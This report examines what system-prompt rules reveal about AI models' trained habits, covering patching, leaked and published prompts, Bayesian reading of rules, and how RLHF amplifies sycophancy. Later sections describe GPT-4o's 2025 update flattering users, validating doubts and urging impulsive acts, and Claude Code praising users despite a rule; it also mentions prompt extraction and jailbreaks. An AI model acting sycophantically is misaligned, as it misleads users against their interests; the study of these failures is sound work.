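# What system prompt rules reveal about the trained habits of AI models

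## What is a system prompt, and why do developers correct behaviour there?

A system prompt is standing text that a developer places before the user's first message to tell an AI model how to behave. Chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which continue a text piece by piece, and the system prompt is the start of that text. Some of it is information, such as the date, the company's products, and news from after the model's training. Much of the rest is rules, many of them prohibitions. Anthropic has at various times told Claude not to open a reply with "Certainly", not to say "genuinely", and not to use bullet points when it declines a request.

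When a system prompt bans a word, readers often infer that the model learned to overuse it in training and that the developer is trying to suppress the habit. Developers have sometimes confirmed this. But a rule can also come from a legal worry, a product decision or a side effect of another instruction, and these causes can look alike from outside. To tell them apart, readers first need to understand how system prompts and training work.

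### What the model reads

When someone types a question into a chat app, the model receives one long sequence of text. The developer's system prompt comes near the start, usually with descriptions of any tools the model may use, such as web search, and the user's message follows. After the model replies, the app adds the reply and the user's next message to the end, and the model processes the whole sequence again. Markers separate the developer's text from the user's, and training teaches the model to prioritize the developer's. But the system prompt still affects the model the way any other text does, by changing which continuations are likely. A rule against a phrase makes the phrase rarer but doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

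Developers can add further instructions later in the conversation. The system prompt Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September 2026, lists six kinds of reminder that the company may send when an automatic filter fires or some other condition is met (Anthropic, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). Anthropic attaches one of these, meant for long conversations, to the user's message.

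Many people use Claude only through other companies' products. These companies connect their software to the model through an API (application programming interface), a service that lets the software send text to the model directly. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the index page for the published texts, every conversation in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps opens with a system prompt, and updates to that prompt do not apply to the API. Developers using the API write a different prompt or none, so the same trained model can behave differently in their products than it does on claude.ai.

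A system prompt can change a model's behaviour enough to change what an observer concludes about the model. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub a test with 1,350 pairs of political requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides. Through the API, with no added instructions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other points of view 41.4% of the time. On claude.ai, where Anthropic's prompt asks for even-handedness, it did so 60.2% of the time. The older Sonnet 5 scored 45.7% through the API and 52.9% on claude.ai, so the newer model was slightly behind without the prompt and clearly ahead with it. Someone who had seen only the app would credit the new model with a tendency that is due in large part to the prompt, or to how strongly the model responds to it. Anthropic says it leaves the system prompt out of its evaluations of conversations about suicide and self-harm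 for a related reason, to get a clearer view of the model itself.

### How training leaves habits behind

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights so that it predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. The resulting model can imitate almost any kind of writing but has no settled manner of its own. Post-training turns this model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects example conversations and trains the model to produce the assistant's side of them. If the people or models that wrote the examples share a tic, the model learns it along with the content.

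Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers, some process scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The score, called the reward signal, can come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. It can also come from a model that ranks answers against written principles, an approach Anthropic calls constitutional AI.

A model can learn a verbal habit without anyone asking for it. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, gave an example in a November 2024 interview, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. In her example, some of the people who compare answers care a lot about semicolons. A colleague who doesn't care about them looks through the data later and can't see why one answer beat another, but the model learns the preference from many such comparisons. Askell offered this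 as a reason why training on human preferences works so well, since the data contain more than anyone could have written down as instructions. For the same reason, a model can also learn preferences that nobody meant to teach.

Reinforcement learning can also turn a slight preference into an obvious one. In a common version, the developer rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model, and a constant β sets the weight of the penalty. If a feature of an answer earns extra reward δ and everything else stays equal, training that fully optimises this objective multiplies the odds of that feature by e^(δ/β).

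Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters choose an answer that opens with "Certainly" 52 times in 100 over an otherwise identical answer. In the usual model of such choices, δ is the logarithm of 52/48, or about 0.08. With β at 0.02, the odds of opening with the word grow by a factor of about 55, so a model that used to open 10% of its answers that way would now do so in about 86%. Real training stops short of the ideal and the score combines many features, so the 86% is not a forecast. In principle, though, a preference too slight for any rater to notice can produce a habit that is obvious to every user.

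In this report, a trained quirk is a recurrent, usually unintended behaviour that comes from a model's training and appears without any instruction to produce it. The last condition is needed because when a model is told to answer briefly and does, we learn that it follows instructions, but not whether training made it terse.

### Why developers patch

A patch is a rule that a developer adds to the system prompt to suppress or correct a behaviour without retraining the model. Askell used the word similarly in the 2024 interview, where she described the prompt as a way to "patch" issues that turn up in a fine-tuned model. Her account of one such patch is still useful as history, though Anthropic has long since replaced the models she was discussing.

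Claude's system prompt once told the model to answer directly, without filler affirmations such as "certainly", "of course", "absolutely", "great" and "sure", and to avoid starting a response with "certainly" in any way. A later version lacked this passage, and Fridman asked why Anthropic had removed it, since it seemed like good guidance. Askell replied that during training the model had picked up the habit of starting basically everything with "certainly", which she called "an artifact of training". She had listed the other words because the model would otherwise have replaced "certainly" with another affirmation. Anthropic removed the passage after it had improved the training and the habit had weakened.

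According to the person who wrote the rule, the usual reading of a prohibition was correct in this case. The developers patched the system prompt first and fixed the behaviour in training later.

Developers follow that order mostly because of cost and speed. To train away a habit, a developer has to find or make suitable data, run the training, and check whether other behaviour has changed. Corrections can have side effects. Askell noted that a model pushed away from constant apology will err towards rudeness, which users may well like less. A prompt edit carries some of the same risk, but the developer can try it on a large batch of test questions, read the answers and revise it. Askell called the system prompt "cheap to iterate on" and, compared with training, "less robust but faster". She added that a developer can later train the prompted behaviour into the model by using the prompt to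 make training data.

She also explained why patches can be worded so forcefully. She did not mind if Claude sometimes said "sure", but she wrote "never, ever" because strong wording might reduce the slips to a couple of percent of replies, where milder wording might leave them at 20 or 30 percent. Capital letters in a prompt therefore reflect how strong the wording had to be to change the model's behaviour, and are a poor measure of how bad the original problem was or how much the developer cared about it.

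Not every phrase in a patch is there to correct a trained habit. The 2024 prompt told Claude to handle controversial topics without claiming to present objective facts. Askell had been trying to make the model more open and neutral, but with early drafts of the passage Claude would talk about how objective it was, so at least part of the wording was there to fix a problem with the drafts.

Published prompts show how quickly developers can change a model's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 has a rule that Claude need not apologise to people who insult it, and that Anthropic added the same rule to the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on 19 November 2025. Both were existing models, and editing the text was enough to change how they were supposed to act. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has two entries for the same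 model, dated 30 October and 9 November 2026, ten days apart. Both entries include information about the suspension of two other Claude models in June 2026, which happened after the model's training data ended.

Developers discover some faults only when a model is nearly finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, describes an example from June 2026, when the company's testers ran long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm and counted how often the model behaved appropriately from start to finish. Through the API, without a system prompt, Fable 5 scored 58% (give or take 14 points), compared with 70% for Mythos Preview, its predecessor in testing. Reviewers found several faults, including a tendency to apply diagnostic labels to users who had not mentioned any diagnosis. Anthropic rewrote parts of the claude.ai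 prompt before release, and with that prompt Fable 5 scored 96% (give or take 6 points). The company left fixing the faults through training to future models.

A jump from 58% to 96% is far outside the margins of error, so patches can be powerful, but this one had limits. One of the faults, telling people that self-harm works as a way of coping, was "less responsive to system prompt steering", and Anthropic said it would consider addressing it in training. The patch also protected only people who used Anthropic's own app. Developers on the API got the unpatched model, along with advice to add comparable safeguards. The patch had a small drawback too, as Fable 5 refused 0.49% of requests on claude.ai in the company's general test of harmless requests, against 0.01% through the API.

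### How outsiders get the texts

Outsiders who want to use system prompt rules to learn about a model's training first need to obtain the rules. They can do this in three main ways, but each leaves something out.

Anthropic publishes its own system prompts. Askell publicly explained the Claude 3 prompt in March 2024. Willison (2024) welcomed this in *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained*, because other providers treated their prompts as a hidden detail. Anthropic now keeps a page for each model with a dated entry for each revision, so readers can easily compare versions. In April 2026, Willison wrote in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products.

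Anthropic publishes and dates these pages itself, so there is little reason to doubt that the words are real, but the pages are incomplete. Anthropic says on its index page that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats run on versions it does not publish. The pages also omit the tool descriptions the model receives, as Willison pointed out in April, and Anthropic publishes nothing comparable for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, its agents for programming and office work.

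The missing part may well be the larger one. In 2025 the writer Drew Breunig went through a leaked copy of Claude's full prompt and counted 16,739 words, nearly 80% of them about tools and when to use them. The rules on tone and conduct that most people associate with system prompts came at the end.

OpenAI released Codex, its coding agent, under an open-source licence in April 2025, so Willison (2025), in *openai/codex*, could link directly to the main prompt. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* calls the agent "fully open-source" and suggests that other developers start from Codex's standard prompt. The repository holds prompt files for particular models, and its history records who changed what and when. A copy of OpenAI's *gpt-5.1-codex-max_prompt.md* (2025), for instance, comes with an engineer's name and the date 19 November 2025.

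The Codex files are about the best possible evidence of the text that the program sends, since anyone can read the code that sends it. They don't show whether OpenAI adds anything on its own servers. Codex is also a programming tool, and many of its rules fit only that job, such as the instruction to prefer a particular search command because it runs faster than the alternatives. The files are therefore no substitute for ChatGPT's rules.

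Users also obtain leaked copies of system prompts by getting a chat model to write out its own instructions. Ásgeir Thor Johnson maintains a large public collection of these, and much of the commentary on prompts depends on it. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) and Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* both use copies from this collection. Leaks are attractive because a good one includes the tool instructions and the notes on memory and files that Anthropic's pages leave out.

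Nobody outside the company can vouch for the whole text. Johnson told Breunig that he ran into various complications in getting Claude to write the prompt out, and that he keeps many files of the same prompt, some tidied to make them easier to read. Another copy, *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026), opens with a note that it summarises about 20 tool definitions and gives the rest "as faithfully as possible". Its page carries a warning that the content is unverified.

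Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude, so readers can check part of a leaked prompt against the official text. The product section of that unverified copy closely matches the wording on Anthropic's own pages, which is some evidence that the copy is genuine. But the copy opens with a ban on something called voice-note blocks, before the point where Anthropic's published prompts begin, so readers can't check that line. Leaked ChatGPT prompts have no official version to compare against.

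### A rule that seemed to vanish

Omissions from a published prompt can mislead even a careful reader, as the rules for ending a conversation show. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5 let Claude use a tool called end_conversation to end a chat with an abusive user after a single warning. The published prompt for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, does not mention the tool. Anthropic wrote instead that Claude deserves respectful engagement and need not become submissive when a person turns abusive. A reader who saw only those two prompts would conclude that Anthropic had withdrawn the ability, or had at least stopped encouraging Claude to use it.

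Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about closing chats, and the model gave detailed rules. It would close a chat if the user asked and confirmed that they understood this was permanent. It would also do so as a last resort against persistent abuse, after several attempts to redirect the conversation and a clear warning. When Willison asked further, the model said the rules came from "a different layer", one of the blocks of text that the app adds after the core prompt depending on which features are on. Willison concluded that Anthropic had once again left crucial portions of the prompt unpublished.

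A model's report of its own prompt can be wrong, though. Even a fluent report may mix the actual prompt with memories from training or plausible inventions, and Willison had no original to check this one against. Two facts support it. Anthropic says that it uses versions it does not publish. The procedure the model described also differs from the old Fable 5 rule, with several attempts at redirection instead of only one warning, so the model was probably not reciting the older page. Anthropic almost certainly sends Claude instructions missing from the public page, but the exact wording of the rules on ending a chat is much less certain.

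Willison also doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own prompts, because text from those prompts might be influencing its opinions. This is his main reason for using an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to write the summaries in his public log of prompt changes, though the model is also cheap.

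## How strongly does a rule suggest that the model has the habit it forbids?

The best-known version of this inference dates from May 2025, when Anthropic released its Claude 4 models and published their system prompts. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compared the text to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did something extremely stupid. He wrote that a system prompt can often be read as a list of the things a model did until its developer told it to stop. For example, a rule against lists in casual chat suggested to him that language models are very prone to answering with lists, and a limit of one question per reply suggested that Claude may once have been too pushy.

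Willison qualified his claim with "often", and he explained other lines in the same prompt differently. He thought Anthropic told Claude not to write malicious code, even for people who seem to have a good reason, to prevent jailbreaks, which are tricks for talking a model out of its rules. He joked that the long passages on copyright showed how little Anthropic wanted to anger Disney. Real warning signs are ambiguous in the same way. A factory may have no-smoking signs because it once had a fire, because its insurer requires them, or because the previous owner left them up.

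### From the rule back to the training

To conclude from a rule that a model has a trained quirk, a reader has to accept five claims:

1. Somebody saw the behaviour, or at least feared it.
2. It occurred in this model.
3. It occurs without the system prompt.
4. Training caused it.
5. It persists now.

If, for illustration, each claim has a 90% chance of being true given the claims above it, all five are true only 59% of the time. A reader can therefore find every step plausible and still be wrong fairly often.

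Developers often base rules on behaviour they have seen. In advice that Willison quoted in 2024, Askell recommended first collecting messages on which the model's default behaviour fails, then looking for a prompt that fixes those failures. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes how the developers of Ark, a coding agent built for research, noticed that the model sometimes wrote changes to files it had never read, which made the changes more likely to fail. They refined their prompt as they ran into problems like this.

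Other developers reuse existing text. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, studied 407 system prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed. They found that 54% of the five-word sequences in the prompt for the coding agent RooCode also appear in the prompt for Cline, as expected, since RooCode's developers started from Cline's code. But a prompt from Tencent's CodeBuddy also shares 50% of its sequences with Cline's, and the sentence in which CodeBuddy introduces itself matches Cline's apart from the name. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether Tencent's engineers tested every shared line or kept some because they were already there.

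A single system prompt can also serve several models. Willison compared the prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they differed only in the product details and one full stop. The rule against opening replies with praise would therefore have appeared in Opus's prompt even if only Sonnet had the habit. Complaints from users don't prove that a model has a habit either. Askell said in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that people had reported Claude getting worse at times when neither the model nor its prompt had changed. She thought they had probably been unlucky with a few answers.

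Even a behaviour that a developer has seen many times may come from the prompt rather than from training. Cursor, a code editor, told a GPT model to call its changes "edits" and not "patches". *Weird system prompt artefacts*, the software company nilenso's collection of conjectures about odd rules, suggests that the model picks up the word from the instructions for its file-editing tool, apply_patch, which repeat it. Without those instructions, the problem might never arise.

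A ban can also make the forbidden behaviour more likely. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 2,500 questions that each had one natural single-word answer, then asked them again with that word forbidden. For 1,004 of the questions, the model had less than a 20% chance of giving the word without the ban. In 62 of those cases, its default answer under the ban contained the word, and the ban had raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points. Part of that rise comes from looking only at the failures, and the ban made almost no difference on average across all 1,004 questions. Still, a ban can occasionally cause a slip that a reader then cites as proof of a stubborn habit.

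Most of Rana's results support the ordinary reading of a slip, which is that the model has a strong tendency to do what the rule forbids. The model broke the ban in 44% of samples when it had been very likely to use the word, compared with 5% when it had been unlikely to. The model is small and its answers were one word long, so these figures may not carry over to a large assistant writing whole paragraphs.

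The behavior a rule forbids can also have a cause outside both the prompt and the training. In July 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, explained some new rules for Grok 4 in a statement that Willison reproduced. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI then told the model not to trust outside sources about its identity. Training presumably contributed to the decision to search, but the name came from the web, so it would be a mistake to conclude that xAI had trained the model to use it.

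A habit may also come from training done by someone else. Cursor told its own model, Composer, in its system prompt that it is not GPT, Grok, Gemini or Claude. nilenso suspects that Composer has the same fault as many open models, which have picked up the names of famous assistants from their training text and claim to be ChatGPT. If so, training did cause the habit, but possibly not Cursor's own training.

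Finally, a rule can stay in a prompt after the reason for it is gone. Anthropic removed its rule against "certainly" only after improved training had weakened the habit, so for a while the prompt may have forbidden something the model no longer did much. nilenso wonders whether a rule in Claude Code against guessing web addresses dates from before that product could search the web. In Anthropic's published prompts, though, outdated rules are probably uncommon, because the company rewrites so much of these short texts that it has many chances to notice them. Patsakis and colleagues found that the words added and removed in a new release totaled, on average, about 1,300 in the Sonnet series and about 1,400 in the Opus series, while recent prompts are about 3,000 words long.

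### Putting numbers on it

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine these doubts. In words, the probability of a quirk after seeing the rule depends on how probable the quirk was beforehand, and on how much more often developers write such a rule when the quirk exists than when it doesn't. As a formula:

P(quirk | rule) = P(rule | quirk) × P(quirk) / (P(rule | quirk) × P(quirk) + P(rule | no quirk) × P(no quirk))

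The vertical bar means "given", so P(rule | quirk) is the chance that the developer writes the rule if the model has the quirk. Dividing that chance by P(rule | no quirk) gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the rule suggests that the model has the quirk. A ratio of 1 means the rule is not evidence either way.

All the numbers in the following table are invented. They show how the calculation behaves and don't estimate anything about real models.

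| Kind of rule | Chance of the quirk beforehand | Chance of the rule with the quirk | Chance of the rule without it | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the quirk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Ordinary style rule | 20% | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |
| (b) Rule that lawyers would want anyway | 20% | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | about 24% |
| (c) Bizarrely specific rule | 1% | 10% | 0.01% | 1,000 | about 91% |

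A thousand imaginary models can illustrate case (a). Two hundred have the quirk, and the developers of 60 of these write the rule. The other 800 don't have it, but the developers of 40 write the rule anyway, perhaps as a precaution or because they copied it. Of the 100 models with the rule, 60 have the quirk, so the ordinary reading, that the rule indicates the quirk, is more likely right than wrong but fails in four cases out of ten.

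In case (b), legal risk gives a developer almost as much reason to write the rule for a well-behaved model as for a badly behaved one. One example is a ban on reproducing song lyrics, such as the one Willison discussed in September 2026. Seeing the ban raises the estimated probability that the model has the habit only from 20% to 24%, so it should barely change a reader's existing opinion of the model.

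In case (c), almost nobody would have guessed the quirk beforehand, but the rule still makes it very probable that the model has it. For example, in April 2026 Willison found a line in OpenAI's Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 that forbids talking about goblins unless they are clearly relevant. Few developers would think of such a rule unless the model had been bringing up goblins when they weren't relevant.

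But the 91% depends heavily on the smallest number in the row, the chance of writing the rule without the quirk, which nobody can measure. If that chance is 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the result drops to about 50%. To defend the 0.01%, a reader has to think of other ways the line could have come about, such as an employee's joke, one embarrassing screenshot, or a confusing word elsewhere in the prompt, and judge them all very rare. Case (a) is less sensitive to this. If developers without the problem write the style rule 15% of the time instead of 5%, the result drops from 60% to 33%.

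Readers can also go wrong by counting the same evidence more than once. Willison pointed out several separate instructions against lists in the Claude 4 prompt. If a reader finds three and gives each the likelihood ratio of 6 from case (a), multiplying them gives 216, which raises a 20% estimate to 98%. That would be right only if the three instructions were independent, but one person's dislike of lists, or one decision about how Claude should sound, could account for all three.

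The starting estimate has to come from evidence other than the rule, such as long use of the model or experience with similar ones. Most people who read a ban on flattery already know that chat assistants flatter. They are right to believe that the model flatters, but the rule adds only a little to their confidence.

### What makes a rule informative

A rule is the strongest evidence of a habit when its wording is exact, because fewer other explanations fit. OpenAI told Codex to edit files with apply_patch and never to try "applypatch" or "apply-patch". It probably wouldn't have banned those two misspellings without having seen a model produce them. nilenso adds that the prompt gives the tool's name clearly, that other tools need no such correction, and that Cursor has a similar line. nilenso guesses that OpenAI used older names for the tool during reinforcement learning and that the model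 retained them.

This rule and Cursor's preference for "edits" over "patches" are both very specific and concern the same tool, but nilenso attributes the misspellings to training and the use of "patches" to the prompt. Odd wording is therefore good evidence that somebody saw the behaviour, but much weaker evidence about where it came from. In case (c), 0.01% may be a reasonable figure for the chance that a developer writes a bizarre rule without having seen the behaviour. The figure should be higher when the hypothesis is that training caused the behaviour, because it must also cover behaviour that the developer saw but that came from a tool's name or a web search.

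If a developer keeps a separate prompt for each model and a rule appears in only one of them, the rule is probably a response to something about that model. This makes the goblin rule stronger evidence of a habit. Rules in the text shared by Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lack this kind of evidence. The comparison is most reliable when the developer wrote both prompts at about the same time, since otherwise a difference may only reflect a change of policy or author.

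A stated reason can strengthen or weaken the case that the model has the habit, depending on what the reason describes. The Ark developers gave the most useful kind of reason, a report of the fault they had seen. Anthropic told Claude Opus 5 to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because such words "come off as disingenuous". Here Anthropic explains why it dislikes the words but doesn't state that the model overused them, although the choice of three particular words makes overuse likely. Breunig assumes the habit is real. He reads the same rule in the Fable 5.1 prompt as a quick fix, and suggests that either the overuse of "honestly" was hard to train out or the company noticed it too late. Cursor told models that users find the largest headings overwhelming, which nilenso reads as a lesson from user feedback or product testing.

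Developers often don't explain why they changed a prompt, even when they work in public. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, captured what 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to their models, and searched the development records of the four open-source agents for the reasons behind changes. Only 48% of the changes they examined came with a direct explanation. Outsiders have to guess the reasons for the rest, and for nearly everything in closed products. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, want developers to document the reason for each change and evidence of its effect. They argue that a prompt shows what developers intend a model to do but does not establish what it will do.

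General rules are weak evidence because a company could have many reasons to write them. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude that it can discuss virtually any topic factually and objectively. Some earlier Claude model may have been evasive or opinionated, but any company that sells an assistant might write the same sentence. Anthropic also tells Claude to note that it isn't a lawyer or financial advisor when people ask for legal or financial advice, but a cautious company would probably write that rule whatever its model's habits were.

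Judging a line by its subject alone can mislead, though. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president of the United States. According to Willison, the line was there to stop the model from denying this, though it looks like background information or perhaps political caution. The model's training data ended too early for it to be confident about the new term, but it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won in 2020.

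A rule is also weaker evidence of a habit if developers copied it from another prompt. Ten prompts with the same copied sentence count as one piece of evidence, which may concern a model that none of the ten products uses. Rules that developers word independently don't have this problem. Patsakis and colleagues found pairs of coding agents, such as Devin and Amp, whose prompts are very close in meaning but share almost no wording. When separate teams keep arriving at the same prohibition, such as the rules against code comments that nilenso calls "pretty universal", the cause may be something common to many models. But such teams also build similar products for similar customers, which could explain the agreement without any shared quirk.

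Capital letters are a poor guide to the strength of a habit, as Askell's reasons for writing "never, ever" showed, although nilenso takes the word IMPORTANT above the Claude Code rule on web addresses as a sign of a strong learned tendency. The larger collection of prompts also gives little support to the idea that emphasis marks the worst behaviour. Patsakis and colleagues used simple keyword matching to sort 4,725 lines with emphatic markers such as CRITICAL or NEVER. They counted 639 on tool use, 478 on file editing and code safety, 468 on formatting, and 56 on harmful content. Developers seem to use emphasis mostly where a small mistake would break the product.

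### What the absence of a rule shows

The absence of a rule is much weaker evidence than its presence. In case (a), developers write the rule for only 30% of the models that have the quirk. Of the thousand imaginary models, 900 have no rule, and 140 of these have the quirk. Seeing no rule therefore lowers the estimate only from 20% to about 16%.

A prompt may lack a rule against a habit because the developer hasn't noticed the habit, doesn't mind it, is correcting it in training, or is controlling it by other means. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eight coding agents in April and July 2026 and found that developers were moving rules about behaviour out of the written prompt and into configuration. If a rule disappears from the prompt of such an agent, the developer may still be enforcing it.

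A missing rule is even weaker evidence when the published prompt is incomplete. Suppose a reader sees only half of the prompt, and the rule is equally likely to be in either half. Finding no rule then lowers the probability of the habit only from 20% to about 18%. Finding the rule still raises it to 60%, because seeing half the prompt halves the chance of finding the rule whether or not the model has the habit, which leaves the likelihood ratio at 6. Most of the unpublished text in Claude's prompts concerns tools, so a missing rule about tone is somewhat stronger evidence than a missing rule about search.

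The absence of a rule is strong evidence that a model lacks a habit only if the developer would almost certainly have written the rule for a model that had it. If that chance were 90%, and everything else stayed as in case (a), the absence of a rule would lower the estimate that the model has the habit from 20% to under 3%. The chance might be that high for a notorious fault that embarrasses the company and responds well to prompting, but few habits fit that description.

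A model can have trained habits that no rule forbids, and Claude's concern for animals is probably one. People who have read the leaked Claude prompts have remarked that nothing in them seems to explain it, and the prompt that Anthropic published for Opus 5 on 9 November 2026 does not mention animals. Since no known instruction asks for the concern, it likely comes from training. Someone who looked for Claude's habits only in Anthropic's prohibitions would miss it. Developers have no reason to forbid a behaviour they are content with, and Anthropic may have intended this one or may simply not object to it.

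## What do rules against flattery, stock phrases and heavy formatting show?

Rules about style are easier to check than most, because anyone can count the compliments, dashes or bullet points in a model's answers. Some researchers have counted these in answers from models running without a system prompt, and others have looked for the causes in the comparisons and scores that developers use in post-training.

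### Flattery

In the system prompt for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic told Claude never to start a response by calling a question or idea good, great, fascinating or any other positive adjective. Instead, "It skips the flattery and responds directly." Willison read the rule as an attempt to restrain language models' natural sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, by praise or by agreement, at the cost of accuracy. He pointed to ChatGPT's trouble with sycophancy a few weeks earlier. Breunig found that the rule was not in the prompt for Claude 3.7, and called it a hotfix "clearly inspired by" the failure of an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Breunig thought the failure came too late for Anthropic to train Claude 4 differently, and that the company added a line to the prompt instead.

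If Willison is right, Claude 4 tended to flatter, but if Breunig is right, Anthropic might have written the rule even for a model that rarely flattered, because a competitor had just embarrassed itself. A scandal at another company raises the chance that a developer writes the rule for a model that doesn't have the problem. In the invented example of an ordinary style rule, raising that chance from 5% to 20% lowers the probability that the model has the quirk from 60% to about 27%.

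The dates fit Breunig's account. The identifiers of both Claude 4 models contain the date 14 May 2025, 16 days after OpenAI began to withdraw its update. But Anthropic had told an earlier Claude in 2024 not to open with "great" or "absolutely", so it also had reasons of its own. Both explanations could be true if Claude had a mild habit that Anthropic tolerated until flattery became a scandal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

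OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of two accounts it published of what went wrong, OpenAI reports that the new version complimented users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI traced the change to post-training. The update combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The button data probably increased the sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

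OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, which is unsurprising if training had taught the model to win approval. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has therefore confirmed every step of the usual inference from a rule to a trained habit. It saw the behaviour in this model, blamed the model's training, and wrote a rule to suppress the behaviour while it prepared a proper fix.

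Outsiders at first blamed GPT-4o's flattery on a line in its system prompt, but OpenAI confirmed that the line was not the cause. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares the two versions line by line, using copies that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted. The old prompt included the instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included the instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The old line seemed a likely cause, especially because Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had written that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Willison later added a correction citing OpenAI's confirmation and other observers' reports that the line had been in the prompt for much longer.

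The added rule was therefore a good guide to the trained habit, while the deleted line suggested a false explanation. A developer who replaces one instruction with another during an emergency may just be removing anything that might make the problem worse, though readers naturally assume that the old instruction caused it.

OpenAI also had a written policy against flattery all along. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, has a section on the subject. He found it concerning that OpenAI had still trained and released a model whose goals so clearly differed from those the company wanted.

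### How training can reward flattery

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when a bias in people's feedback will make a model more sycophantic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores answers by predicting which ones people would choose, and training pushes the AI model towards higher-scoring answers. For questions from users who hold a false belief, they compared answers that agree with the user with answers that correct the mistake. If the push towards higher scores is weak, sycophancy increases when the agreeing answers score higher on average.

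The average score can mislead when training is stronger, because the highest-scoring answers count for more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model agrees with the user's mistake in 30% of its answers. Every correcting answer scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is charming and scores 4, so agreeing answers average only 0.4. Shapira and colleagues use an idealised model in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(s × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The strength of the training, s, is the inverse of the penalty weight β in the earlier formula.

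At a strength of 0.1, agreement falls from 30% to 29%. At a strength of 1, it rises to 50%, although the scores haven't changed and still favour correction on average. A developer who looked only at average scores would conclude that this reward signal discourages flattery.

The starting model also matters. If it is confident of the facts and so almost never agrees with a mistake, training has little agreement to amplify. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they considered.

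An assistant can also learn flattery from the models that grade its answers. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) prepared two answers to each of 100 questions in which the user expresses an opinion, making one answer more sycophantic than the other. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time. Three commercial models used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. Specialised reward models came closer to the human rate. The three judges are old models now, but companies including Anthropic do use models to rank answers in training. If the judge favours flattering answers, an assistant can learn to flatter even though the developer's human raters never preferred it.

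### "You're absolutely right"

Anthropic had another rule against flattery in the prompt for Claude Code, its programming agent. The rule told the model to avoid "over-the-top validation or excessive praise" and gave "You're absolutely right" as an example. According to nilenso, the rule didn't work well enough, and users kept getting this kind of praise.

A rule that fails in this way is better evidence of a trained habit than one that succeeds. When a model obeys, a user can't tell whether it would have behaved the same way without the rule. But if it keeps praising people after the developer has told it to stop, the praise is unlikely to come from the prompt, unless another part of the prompt encourages it. The rule's wording also suggests a trained habit, since it is hard to think of a legal or commercial reason to ban "You're absolutely right" in particular. The phrase also appears outside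 Claude Code, in Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a sycophantic answer, which begins, "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

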